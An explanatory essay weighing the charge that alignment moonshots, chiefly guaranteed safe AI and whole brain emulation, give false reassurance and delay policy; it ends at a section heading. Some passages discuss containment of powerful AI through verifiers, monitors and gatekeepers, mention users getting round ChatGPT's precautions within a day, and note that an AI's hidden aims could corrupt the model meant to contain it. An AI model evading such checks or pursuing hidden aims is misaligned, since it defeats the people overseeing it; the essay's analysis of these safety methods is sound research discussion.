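# The charge that alignment moonshots are comforting distractions

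## What the charge says and what counts as a moonshot

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Most of that work concerns the kind of system that companies already sell. A smaller part goes into alignment moonshots, which are research programmes that would solve much of the safety problem if they worked, but that most observers, often including their backers, think are unlikely to work. One such programme aims to prove mathematically that an AI's actions stay within safe limits, and another aims to run a copy of a human brain as a computer program. Beyond technical objections, some critics say that moonshots comfort people who ought to be alarmed, take up researchers the field cannot spare, and give governments a reason to put off decisions. Defenders reply that a field without a proven method should not ignore approaches that are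 unlikely to work, and some add that everyday alignment work is more dangerously comforting than moonshots are.

An exchange in the British parliament, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), comes close to what the critics have in mind. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms every human being. He said companies had made a race towards it their explicit goal. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not take up the idea. She described the work of existing regulators, the more than 30 models that the government's AI Security Institute had tested, and a consortium giving out £15 million for alignment research. Three weeks earlier, the government had cited the same fund as research that would keep advanced AI controllable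 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

The resemblance is partial, because the minister gave no odds that the research would succeed and did not tell the House to wait for it. She closed by arguing that Britain would be safest if it were competitive in AI, and *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported this economic argument as the government's reason for dismissing the call. Other peers had doubts unrelated to research. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but out of reach while Donald Trump was president, and Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. A choice was certainly pending, though. Earlier that week, a Liberal Democrat peer had complained that the governing party's manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, but that eighteen months later there was neither a consultation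 nor a draft law. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reproduces those questions.

The case that critics describe involves different facts. In an invented example, a laboratory director tells a minister that her team may one day be able to prove AI systems safe, and puts the odds at three per cent. An adviser leaves the odds out of the briefing note. The minister then tells parliament that legislation would be premature while such promising research is under way. A documented case like this is hard to find. Several things go wrong in the example, and any of them could happen without the others.

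### Moonshots and ordinary alignment work

Prosaic alignment, or mainstream alignment work, is alignment work on AI built with today's methods. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers they preferred. They also study its internal workings, which is called interpretability, and test it before release. The programme thesis of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British government research programme, explains the logic of these tests, or evals. An evaluator samples the model's answers to a finite set of questions, estimates how often it behaves unsafely, and clears it for public release if that rate is below a threshold. But the questions never cover everything the model will encounter in use.

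A moonshot must be unlikely to work but able to solve the problem if it does. Many small improvements to testing will probably fail, but they aren't moonshots, and no government would delay a law because of one. A method that would solve the problem and was almost certain to work would be the plan rather than a moonshot.

Provable safety is the moonshot with the most money behind it. Its main form is guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals whose three parts Nora Ammann describes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes the effects of anything the AI might do. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks, relative to the world model, that the AI's output meets the specification within stated bounds, for instance that a component has at most a one per cent chance of overheating. The AI never acts on the world directly.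 In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening*, David Dalrymple, who founded the ARIA programme, compared the arrangement to handling uranium, in that the material stays dangerous and the engineering effort goes into the containment vessel.

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as a computer program. The hope is that a mind copied from a person would keep human values and so be easier to trust than one trained from scratch. Deep theory of agents, or agent foundations, is the search for a mathematical account of what it is to have goals, reason about oneself and make plans, so that people could predict how a far more capable system would behave.

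Whether a programme counts as a moonshot can change. Dalrymple's original plan clearly was one, and even the sympathetic explainer *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* granted that it might look extremely ambitious. Ammann claims less for guaranteed safe AI. She thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, and she denies that it would solve all of AI risk. ARIA's £59 million programme has narrowed as well. Its *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI advanced faster than the programme had projected, which falsified one of its working hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme now builds tools that let AI agents write formally verified software, and it has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. This work is much closer to ordinary engineering, so a critic who calls the programme a distant dream is describing an earlier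 version of it.

### Four claims in one charge

The first claim is that moonshots give false reassurance, meaning more confidence in a remedy than the evidence supports. The invented director did not give false reassurance, since she stated her odds. The adviser introduced the error. To establish the claim, a critic has to compare what some audience believes about a plan with what it could reasonably believe. Showing that the plan has a low chance of success is not enough, because that doesn't establish what the audience believes.

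Two critics have argued that provable safety is oversold or infeasible. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained of papers that substantially over-claim, and argued that a proof relative to a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, in an essay that Ammann quotes at length and answers, argues that advocates expect proofs of zero failure for systems in the physical world and that such proofs cannot be obtained. Neither critic claims that provable safety has led ministers to relax, and Hatfield-Dodds says that he likes formal verification and wants it in the field's portfolio.

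A second claim is that moonshots occupy researchers who could be doing something else. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative, and it depends on talent fungibility, the extent to which researchers on one agenda could do equally useful work on another. A logician who would otherwise leave the field takes nothing away from it by working on proofs. Hatfield-Dodds makes a small version of this claim when he says he would rather researchers spent their time directly on threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and why. The claim can hold even if everybody involved judges the moonshot's odds correctly.

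The charge also includes deferral, the claim that moonshots let policymakers put off hard choices. Supporting this claim requires some reason to think that policymakers would have made those choices sooner without the moonshots. The Lords debate is weak evidence of that, because the minister and the sceptical peers had plenty of other reasons for their positions. Accounts from campaigners who brief politicians also suggest that moonshots cause little of the delay. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, the campaign group whose support Lord Hunt acknowledged when opening his debate, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that most lawmakers he meets have not heard of artificial general intelligence or the risk of extinction. Those lawmakers cannot have taken comfort in moonshots meant to address a danger they had never heard of. In *The current bottleneck is political will*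 (2026), the head of the French think tank CeSIA finds that policymakers are comforted by a simpler belief, that the companies building AI must know how to make it safe. If moonshots do delay policy, they more likely do so through the advisers, officials and lobbyists who know enough to cite them.

The psychological claim is that people choose moonshots for comfort, because an absorbing technical puzzle is easier to live with than a frightening political problem. This is a charge of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it and finding the arguments afterwards. Even if this were true of every researcher on a programme, it would not change the programme's chances of success, but it would be a reason to discount what those researchers say about them.

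Nobody seems to have put all four together with moonshots as the target. Alfour comes closest. He describes a community that keeps producing clever alternatives to telling lawmakers the plain truth, draws money and talent away from those who would tell it, and sees its avoidance as professionalism. He reports that when he raised funds, people repeatedly asked why they should not back some less problematic project. But the alternatives he lists are evals, interpretability, jobs in the safety departments of AI companies, and think tanks that leave extinction out of their briefings. Most of that is mainstream work. The charge against moonshots combines doubts about feasibility from engineers such as Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson with an account of avoidance from campaigners who were mostly criticizing something else.

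### When it is reasonable to wait

Two older ideas help explain the claim about deferral. Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means taking more risk because one expects protection from the consequences, as when a driver with full cover parks on a rough street. Mitigation deterrence, a term from climate policy, means delaying or reducing action now because a remedy may come later, for example cutting emissions less because machines may one day remove carbon from the air.

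Neither has to involve a mistake. Suppose that superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe with probability *p* and loss *L*, and that a pause, meaning a binding halt or limit on training more capable systems, would cost *C* and remove the danger. The pause is then worth having if *pL* is greater than *C*. Now suppose there is also a research programme with probability *q* of delivering a complete remedy in time. The pause helps only if the research fails, so it is worth having if *p*(1 − *q*)*L* is greater than *C*.

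In an invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance (*p*) of a loss of 1,000, and a pause that would prevent it costs 80. Without the research the pause is worth 100, so a government should take it. A programme with a true three per cent chance of success (*q*) lowers that to 97, so the government should still pause. Waiting is justified only if *q* is above 20 per cent, as it would be if the programme really had a 50 per cent chance. If the government believed the chance was 30 per cent when it was three, it would value the pause at 70 and wrongly decline it. A long shot whose odds are judged correctly can change only a decision that was already close, so the deferral claim depends heavily on the claim about false reassurance. Deferral can still happen without false reassurance, since a minister who wants to do nothing may cite research without believing in it, and a company that would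 bear only part of the loss may gamble on a remedy whose odds it knows.

The sum leaves out the possibility that a pause may not remove the danger, and that restraint can help research as well as compete with it. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects that the policy campaigners name no mechanism by which going slower would produce more care. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of CeSIA argues that if aligning a superintelligence is hard, the case for political action is stronger, because that action gives the research the time it needs.

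### Three camps

The dispute is mainly over where the next researcher, pound or hour of a minister's attention should go. Defenders of moonshots want more of these resources to go to plans that are unlikely to succeed but would have a large payoff. Ammann argues for serious investment in guaranteed safe AI as part of a portfolio of methods, so that the best available protection is in place whenever powerful AI arrives. Part of the defenders' case is that the alternatives are weak. ARIA argues in its thesis that evals and similar techniques cannot be relied on for safety, even in combination. John Wentworth is similarly critical of the field as a whole, and in *The Field of AI Alignment* he compares most safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

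Defenders of prosaic work think that ordinary methods are making progress, but they are not all optimistic. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), one of them guesses that the job is 10 to 20 per cent done and behind schedule, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying more time. The third camp, which includes Alfour and the head of CeSIA, puts policy first. The head of CeSIA calls further study of risks that people already understand well enough to act on "a form of avoidance", but insists in *The current bottleneck is political will* that the argument is not a case for stopping research.

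The two sides overlap. Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic about proofs, and Ammann, who defends them, both want a portfolio. In a reply to *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, a technical alignment researcher denies that colleagues generally think a technical solution would be enough, and says that practically all of them also talk about governance. Dalrymple, the best-known advocate of provable safety, has handed the ARIA programme to Ammann and stayed on as an adviser. By the time of his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he had moved to a different idea, cultivating wisdom and a widening concern for others in AI systems themselves.

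## Provable safety: the sceptics' objections and the replies

How reassuring provable safety should be depends on what it could deliver, and its advocates have promised different amounts. In 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented it as the only path to advanced AI that people could be sure of controlling. A year later both men joined a larger group that made a more cautious case. Some of the disagreement arises because critics often have the first version in mind and defenders often reply with the second.

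### What the advocates propose

Guaranteed safe AI uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to protect the world from a powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. The weakest option for the world model is to have none, and an opaque simulator trained on data ranks only slightly higher. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank well above both. Specifications range from the impressions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers come in eleven grades, from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to check, and only the top three give the strong guarantees the group wants.

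In their example of a self-driving car, the model covers the car's components, other road users and the weather, and the specification is a ranked rulebook. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a backup system takes over and keeps to a smaller set of core rules. The group argues that tests alone cannot guarantee safety. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users got round its precautions within a day.

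*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a much more ambitious scheme, in which the only advanced AI deployed would be proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Chips would run nothing else. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would translate those algorithms into ordinary code that a verifier can handle. The scheme is attractive because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. One checker is about 300 lines of Python, and no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. The scheme also needs a law, which Tegmark and Omohundro compare to drug approval, requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to reject uncertified code.

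### From the model to the world

Andrew Dickson illustrates the limits of proof with the verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification guaranteed the program's internal design, but not a successful landing, or even that the computer running the program wouldn't short-circuit. He argues that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and any description of a physical system is simplified and uncertain.

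Ammann agrees, but replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a simplified model need not be false. She relies on sound over-approximation, meaning a model that allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that could not. Her example is a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50. If that is true and the equipment is safe below 50, nobody needs to predict the exact temperature. Where the builders cannot say how likely something is, they can leave the probability open and require the proof to hold in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people this way, covering the range of things a person might do without predicting what that person will do.

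She answers Dickson's point about starting conditions in a similar way. He argues that predicting what happens to a body or a city takes detailed measurements of its present state, which nobody can collect. That is true of exact prediction, but a bound can be set with much less data. It still needs some, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

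It is hard to make a model loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful. A model that allows any outcome is sound, but it can't be used to prove safety. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment beneath Ammann's post, calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. Ammann's illustration doesn't supply one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, with three extra springs standing in for the soft rubber of the bat, and the robot learned to beat most human players. But as she notes, nobody has certified how far the springs depart from real rubber. A few errors of that kind are tolerable in table tennis but not in a safety proof.

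Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models must be possible. An AI that could carry out a complicated and disastrous plan would have to predict the world reliably, so any AI powerful enough to be a serious danger implies that accurate models can exist. But this doesn't show that people could use such a model for verification. It might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit, and the group acknowledges that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. A verifier also needs a broader model than an attacker does, because it has to cover every harmful outcome that matters, while the attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan.

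Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also worried that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are accurate in the conditions where such systems would operate, and that a specification can forbid an AI from leaving those conditions. The worry seems minor, since a missing fact about cells or people is more likely to spoil a proof than new physics is.

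### What a proof is worth when the model may be wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI running a chemical plant will cause serious harm with a probability of at most one in a million, according to the model. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that the model omits something that matters, such as a reaction nobody thought to include, and that in this case the proof says nothing about what will happen. The strongest claim anyone can then make is that the probability of harm is at most

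0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.020001

or about 2 per cent. That is 20,000 times the figure on the certificate. Tightening the proof to one in a billion would leave the total at about 2 per cent, whereas halving the chance of an omission would halve it. The 2 per cent is a ceiling, since some omissions would do no damage. If only one in ten led to harm, the risk would be about 0.2 per cent, which is still 2,000 times the certified figure.

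The risk that the model is wrong grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and conclude that a plan proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent over ten steps but only about 90 per cent over a thousand. One of their remedies is to approve an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

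Dickson expects that guarantees will cover short periods at best, and some critics think that would make them useless. Ammann responds by proposing a design in which a simple, cautious controller backs up the advanced one. The verifier then only has to show that the cautious controller could still bring the system to safety from wherever the advanced one is about to take it, which may require checking just two steps ahead. For example, a hypothetical delivery drone could follow any route its AI chose, provided that a simple autopilot could land it safely from each of the next two positions.

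Monitors reduce the 2 per cent ceiling. If a monitor noticed nine omissions out of ten in time for the backup to act, the ceiling would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but remarks that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. A proof and a monitor can still be useful together, because the proof depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. His objection to the word "guarantee" is fair, though. Beneath Ammann's post, a researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI and mostly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds called the name a misnomer if the method only adds imperfect layers of protection. Monitors also help only where there is a safe fallback, such as shutting down a chemical plant, so they would not help with a virus that has begun to spread and cannot be recalled.

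Dickson's charge that advocates expect proofs of zero failure is true of some, such as Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of AI that provably never lies, never escapes and never invents biological weapons. Ammann replies that proofs come in several strengths. Some establish a fact outright, for instance that two subsystems will never run at the same time. Others put a reliable upper limit on a probability. The weakest show that an estimate will approach the truth as the computer does more work, but not how wrong it is today. The 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI covers all three. Dickson adds that a weaker guarantee may be of little use against the worst dangers. Few people would feel safe with a machine that had at most a one per cent chance of producing a deadly pathogen.

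### The DNA synthesis machine

The argument over what a specification can capture has centred on the DNA synthesis machine, which builds genetic material to order. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. Among other safeguards, the design software would produce only what is provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

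In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in human bodies does. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level over years. For comparison, he cites work from 2022 in which researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

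Omohundro replied beneath Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed automatically judging which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish that the machine cannot make anything else. This version needs no new biology, only a comparison with a list and tamper-resistant hardware. It is hard to reconcile with the 2023 passage about design software, but the engineering is plausible, and Dalrymple and colleagues likewise mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. However, a scientist with a new and harmless sequence would have to wait for the board to approve it.

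Ammann would go further, using over-approximation. She argues that guaranteeing a virus will not infect people doesn't require simulating an illness, because it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. She accepts that this test would block some useful gene therapies and that the full system she imagines is beyond current capabilities. The test would also miss poisons, which the 2024 paper lists among the substances a safe synthesiser should refuse to help produce.

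The phrase "provably safe DNA synthesis" covers all of these proposals, though they differ enormously in difficulty. Listeners will probably picture a machine that understands biology, but the version closest to being buildable is a locked machine with an approved list. The phrase could therefore give false reassurance even if nobody says anything untrue.

In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood settings when they argue that the method is feasible, and to powerful AI in general when they argue that the world needs it. He grants that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up. Securing power grids, water supplies and software would reduce the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do, even if no one ever proves anything about a chatbot. That is a good reason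 to fund the work, but it does not show that anyone could safely use a general-purpose AI behind a verifier. Another participant asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit within such limits.

### Logic, hardware and competition

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, also argues that AI models are far too big to verify. Even a small one contains billions of numbers, and proofs that treat those numbers as exact ignore the rounding errors that real computers make. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro agrees about today's large models. Their verifier would check the plan or program that the AI produces, along with a proof that the AI must supply, rather than the AI's internals.

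A more general objection to provable safety appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem holds that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a checker could tell whether any program would ever send a forbidden command, it could also tell whether any calculation ever finishes, because it could be applied to a program that performs the calculation and then sends the command. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every calculation, whether it finishes.

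But a gatekeeper can turn away any program that arrives without a valid proof, so it does not have to judge every program. Checking a proof only means confirming that each step follows from the ones before. The theorem still limits this approach, because the gatekeeper will also turn away harmless programs for which nobody found a proof. Omohundro gives the same answer to the related argument from Turing's result, saying that engineers can design software to be verifiable and so need not verify arbitrary software. The operating-system kernel seL4 shows that this is possible for a useful program, although Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe the human effort behind it as gargantuan.

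Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is the only path to safety. By that theorem, any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have a finite number of states, if no proof exists that a computer is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that sequence. The argument works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But a system isn't necessarily dangerous because nobody has proved it safe, since the proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find. A proof also doesn't protect a real machine that differs from its description. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken formally verified systems through the hardware underneath.

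Dickson asks how a buyer who is given a proof about a machine can know that it describes the machine in front of them, with no hidden flaws or altered circuits. A company's proof is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which system it is about. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular system, and she accepts that the assurance depends on trusting that hardware. The second thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme, which ARIA published in May 2026, still lists the problem as an open challenge.

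It is also unclear whether anyone would accept these restrictions. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-checkable software can match machine learning at what it does best. If it can't, a developer who insisted on it would lose to one who did not. He adds that a short loop of code could turn an AI restricted to answering questions into one that acts by itself. Omohundro replies that nobody has to give up machine learning. A powerful AI could accept precisely stated problems and return solutions with proofs, and hardware controls would stop people from running it any other way. The scheme would then depend on enforcement. Omohundro thought regulation could manage this if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, but he worried that models small enough for a mobile phone might soon be able to cause harm.

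### Whether AI's help comes too late

Every version of provable safety relies on AI to do work that would take people far too long. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's routes, an AI converts its own knowledge into verifiable code. They feared that only an AI with roughly human-level general abilities could do this, by which time it might be too late. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but argues that building the models and writing the specifications are harder. Experts have spent millions of hours on the underlying science, and he doubts that anything short of superintelligence would make these tasks feasible in time.

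AI help with the proofs themselves has come early. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI systems proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a large formal library in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Ammann cites a rise from 26 to 63 per cent in a single year on another set of problems. The strongest sign is that in late 2025 the Safeguarded AI programme moved £18 million, earmarked for adapting AI models to its needs, into tools because general AI was improving faster than it had expected. ARIA now plans for fleets of AI agents that produce formal proofs in parallel, and has set out to rebuild proof-checking software around them because the existing tools suit human users. This progress suggests that useful help with proofs does not have to wait for superintelligence, although Dickson never claimed that it did.

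The evidence on models and specifications is thinner and less encouraging. Ammann hoped that AI assistants would draft parts of a model and generate awkward examples to expose its mistakes, and she pointed to early systems that could do some of this. ARIA's second thesis still treats a common language for modelling complex physical systems as a long-term bet. It also notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. One ARIA team, working on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 professionals to model how the industry operates. AI can speed up such work, but Ammann does not want it to take over completely, because its errors or hidden aims could then enter the model that is supposed to contain it. In the chemical plant example, AI has made the one-in-a-million figure much easier to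 obtain but has done less to reduce the 2 per cent.

### What became of ARIA's programme

ARIA's first thesis for Safeguarded AI, published in early 2024, had a political aim as well as a technical one. The programme would show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Its three strands covered the tools for modelling and proof, the machine learning that would use them, and trials in industry.

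Late in 2025 ARIA turned away from the machine-learning strand and put more into the tools. It later redirected the industrial strand towards cybersecurity. It also cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems, but let the existing projects finish. Ammann, who had by then taken over from Dalrymple as director, adds a reason in the second thesis besides the speed of AI progress. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims instead at resilience, meaning software and infrastructure that are harder to attack. Its 2026 funding call asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that could be verified with current methods, and invited other teams to test the results adversarially. This comes close to the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds had asked for.

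The sceptics can claim some vindication, because the programme has moved towards work they considered feasible. Software is the setting where a model is easiest to get right, and Dickson had always thought it worthwhile to verify code. But ARIA gave the speed of AI and the slowness of politics as its reasons for the change, and did not announce that modelling the physical world had proved impossible. How far the new work counts as AI safety is disputed. One participant in the discussion beneath Ammann's post said that better software security would be great but was not really an AI safety agenda. Another answered that any plan to use a trusted AI for protection fails if somebody steals a copy of it.

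This history gives little support to the charge that provable safety encouraged governments to defer action, since both versions of it required them to act. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted binding rules on hardware, and ARIA, in its first thesis, hoped for wide agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. A minister who believed in either plan would have had negotiations to start and probably a law to draft. She could still have used the plan as an excuse to put off the law until the technology was ready, but ARIA's published account contains no sign that anyone did.

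The case for false reassurance is somewhat stronger. Anyone who took the first thesis as a forecast that gatekeepers would be in place for the most powerful AI was too confident, and ARIA has published its reasons for changing its expectations. People who only wanted comfort would have had little reason to do that, or to give up an £18 million strand. But changing its goal can also let a programme avoid failing. The programme keeps its £59 million budget, and by the time it ends in late 2027 it will have run a smaller test than ARIA first planned of its original proposition, that a verifier can make powerful AI safe to use in the physical world.

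## Brain emulation: the objections and the replies

Provable safety requires someone to specify which outcomes are acceptable. Whole brain emulation would avoid much of that task, because a copied person should already have human values. Critics mostly object that it will arrive too late to matter. A few argue that the research would make AI more dangerous long before it produced a copied mind.

### What the copies would do

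Dalrymple has advocated this moonshot as well as provable safety. He discusses it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for the field, and Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who had also written about emulation. Dalrymple had called his plan the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads (emulations of people) before 2040, "given unlimited funding". Such a project would copy alignment researchers and run the copies faster than the originals, so that their work could keep pace with AI.

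A forum essay makes a broader case for developing emulation before human-level AI. Digital people could supervise AI systems cheaply and at closer to the systems' own speed. They would narrow the gap in power between people and machines, and businesses that could hire them would have less reason to build AI. A society with digital criminals would also learn to police large computers. The essay concedes that emulation technology might speed up AI, and that the rapid social change it brings could leave governments less able to deal with AI.

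The case for trusting a copy rests on the difference between emulating a mind and imitating one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would run the processes that produced the diary, so it should behave like the writer in new situations too. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes approximating an upload by training an AI to imitate a person, which would be much easier than copying a brain but gives up some of this advantage.

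A detailed 2026 assessment of emulation as a safety plan questions whether even a perfect copy would deserve more trust than a well-tested AI. Not all people are trustworthy, and nobody knows how a person would behave as a program with enormous responsibilities. Developers can also inspect an AI's internals more easily than an emulation's. Sandberg answers in the dialogue that human minds usually go wrong in ways that other people recognise. That is an advantage, but only if the copy is accurate.

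### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

Copying a brain accurately involves two tasks. The first is to scan a particular brain and record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Technicians would preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them through microscopes, and use software to trace the cells from one slice to the next. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections. The second task is to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience.

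The roundworm *C. elegans* shows why a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. It has about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986, but they still have no accurate emulation of it. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that worms are hard to record. He writes that the best recordings capture about half the neurons of a worm held still and under a third when it crawls, because its head moves too fast for the instruments. This is a fair reason not to generalize from the worm to every other animal. But it also confirms that researchers need recordings of living brains as well as wiring diagrams, and no one can record every neuron in a mammal.

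Dalrymple bases his argument that the task is manageable on how fast people think. Reactions take a fraction of a second, too little time for chemicals to diffuse far, so the relevant processing must happen electrically in the membranes of neurons and at the tiny gaps between them. A copy could then leave out most of the brain's chemistry. He thinks the copy would need more than the shapes of cells, because different proteins in the membranes make neurons behave differently. He puts the chance that measuring these proteins will be a serious obstacle at about 70 per cent.

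A commenter on the dialogue objected that the argument covers three-second reactions, while useful thought takes five minutes or more and may depend on slower changes in the brain. Connection strengths change over minutes and hours, and the wiring changes over days. A copy without these changes would resemble the patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories. The dialogue credits this comparison to Dalrymple himself. Such a copy might answer a question sensibly, but it could not work on a research problem for a month and build on its findings.

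The rules of change are also the hardest to discover. The methods that can see individual connections destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same connections over several days. Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal, since sedatives, lack of sleep and minor genetic differences all affect memory or thinking. The 2026 assessment suggests that an upload with slightly wrong rules might be effectively drunk or insane.

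Dalrymple suggested that if people can break hard problems into small pieces, many short-lived copies might solve them without any copy needing to learn. He was unsure whether this was true. He added that even with a complete account of how connections change, he did not think uploading would save the world, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing it.

### Dates and costs

Schons gives estimates that he calls optimistic. If researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. A human one might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows an error of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains rather than copy one person, so a safety plan that relies on emulating trusted individuals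 would take even longer.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly predicts that human emulation will happen, but probably not for a few decades. One of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report, so this is not an independent forecast. The 2026 assessment also draws heavily on that report.

Recent results in animals are consistent with a long wait. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the full wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, to model how the fly responds to sugar. The simulated activity roughly matched recordings from real flies, but the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly, court or learn. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a supercomputer model of mouse cortex for virtual experiments. The model covers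 only the cortex and is far from a copy of any individual mouse.

Estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain vary by a factor of about 40. In the dialogue, Dalrymple calculated that the job would take about 600,000 microscopes ten years and cost about $120 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a similar budget of $100 billion for mapping the wiring. Dalrymple's cheaper option was to use powerful X-ray machines, at about $3 billion. That option assumes the machines become ten times faster, and it would work only if a neuron's shape reveals which proteins it contains. The 2026 assessment suggests about $4 billion for microscopes that combine two existing techniques, although nobody has yet used the combination.

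Running a copy would also be expensive. The assessment estimates that each emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times human speed, but ten times is unlikely because the chips would have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, even a copy working five times as fast as a person would cost $8,000 for each hour of human-equivalent work, about 40 times the cost of a senior professional's time. One per cent of the AI chips forecast to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 50 copies.

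These running costs may be too low. A straightforward simulation would need 400,000 to a million chips, and the author reaches the smaller number mainly by assuming that the program can skip idle connections. Storing the data on all the connections would still take three to five petabytes, or roughly 37,500 to 62,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each, so most of the author's range seems to require compression as well. Schons also gives 20,000 chips, but his figure is for the simplest possible model of a neuron. The closest attempt so far, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120th of real speed, and the researchers had to guess most of the wiring.

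### What $100 million would buy

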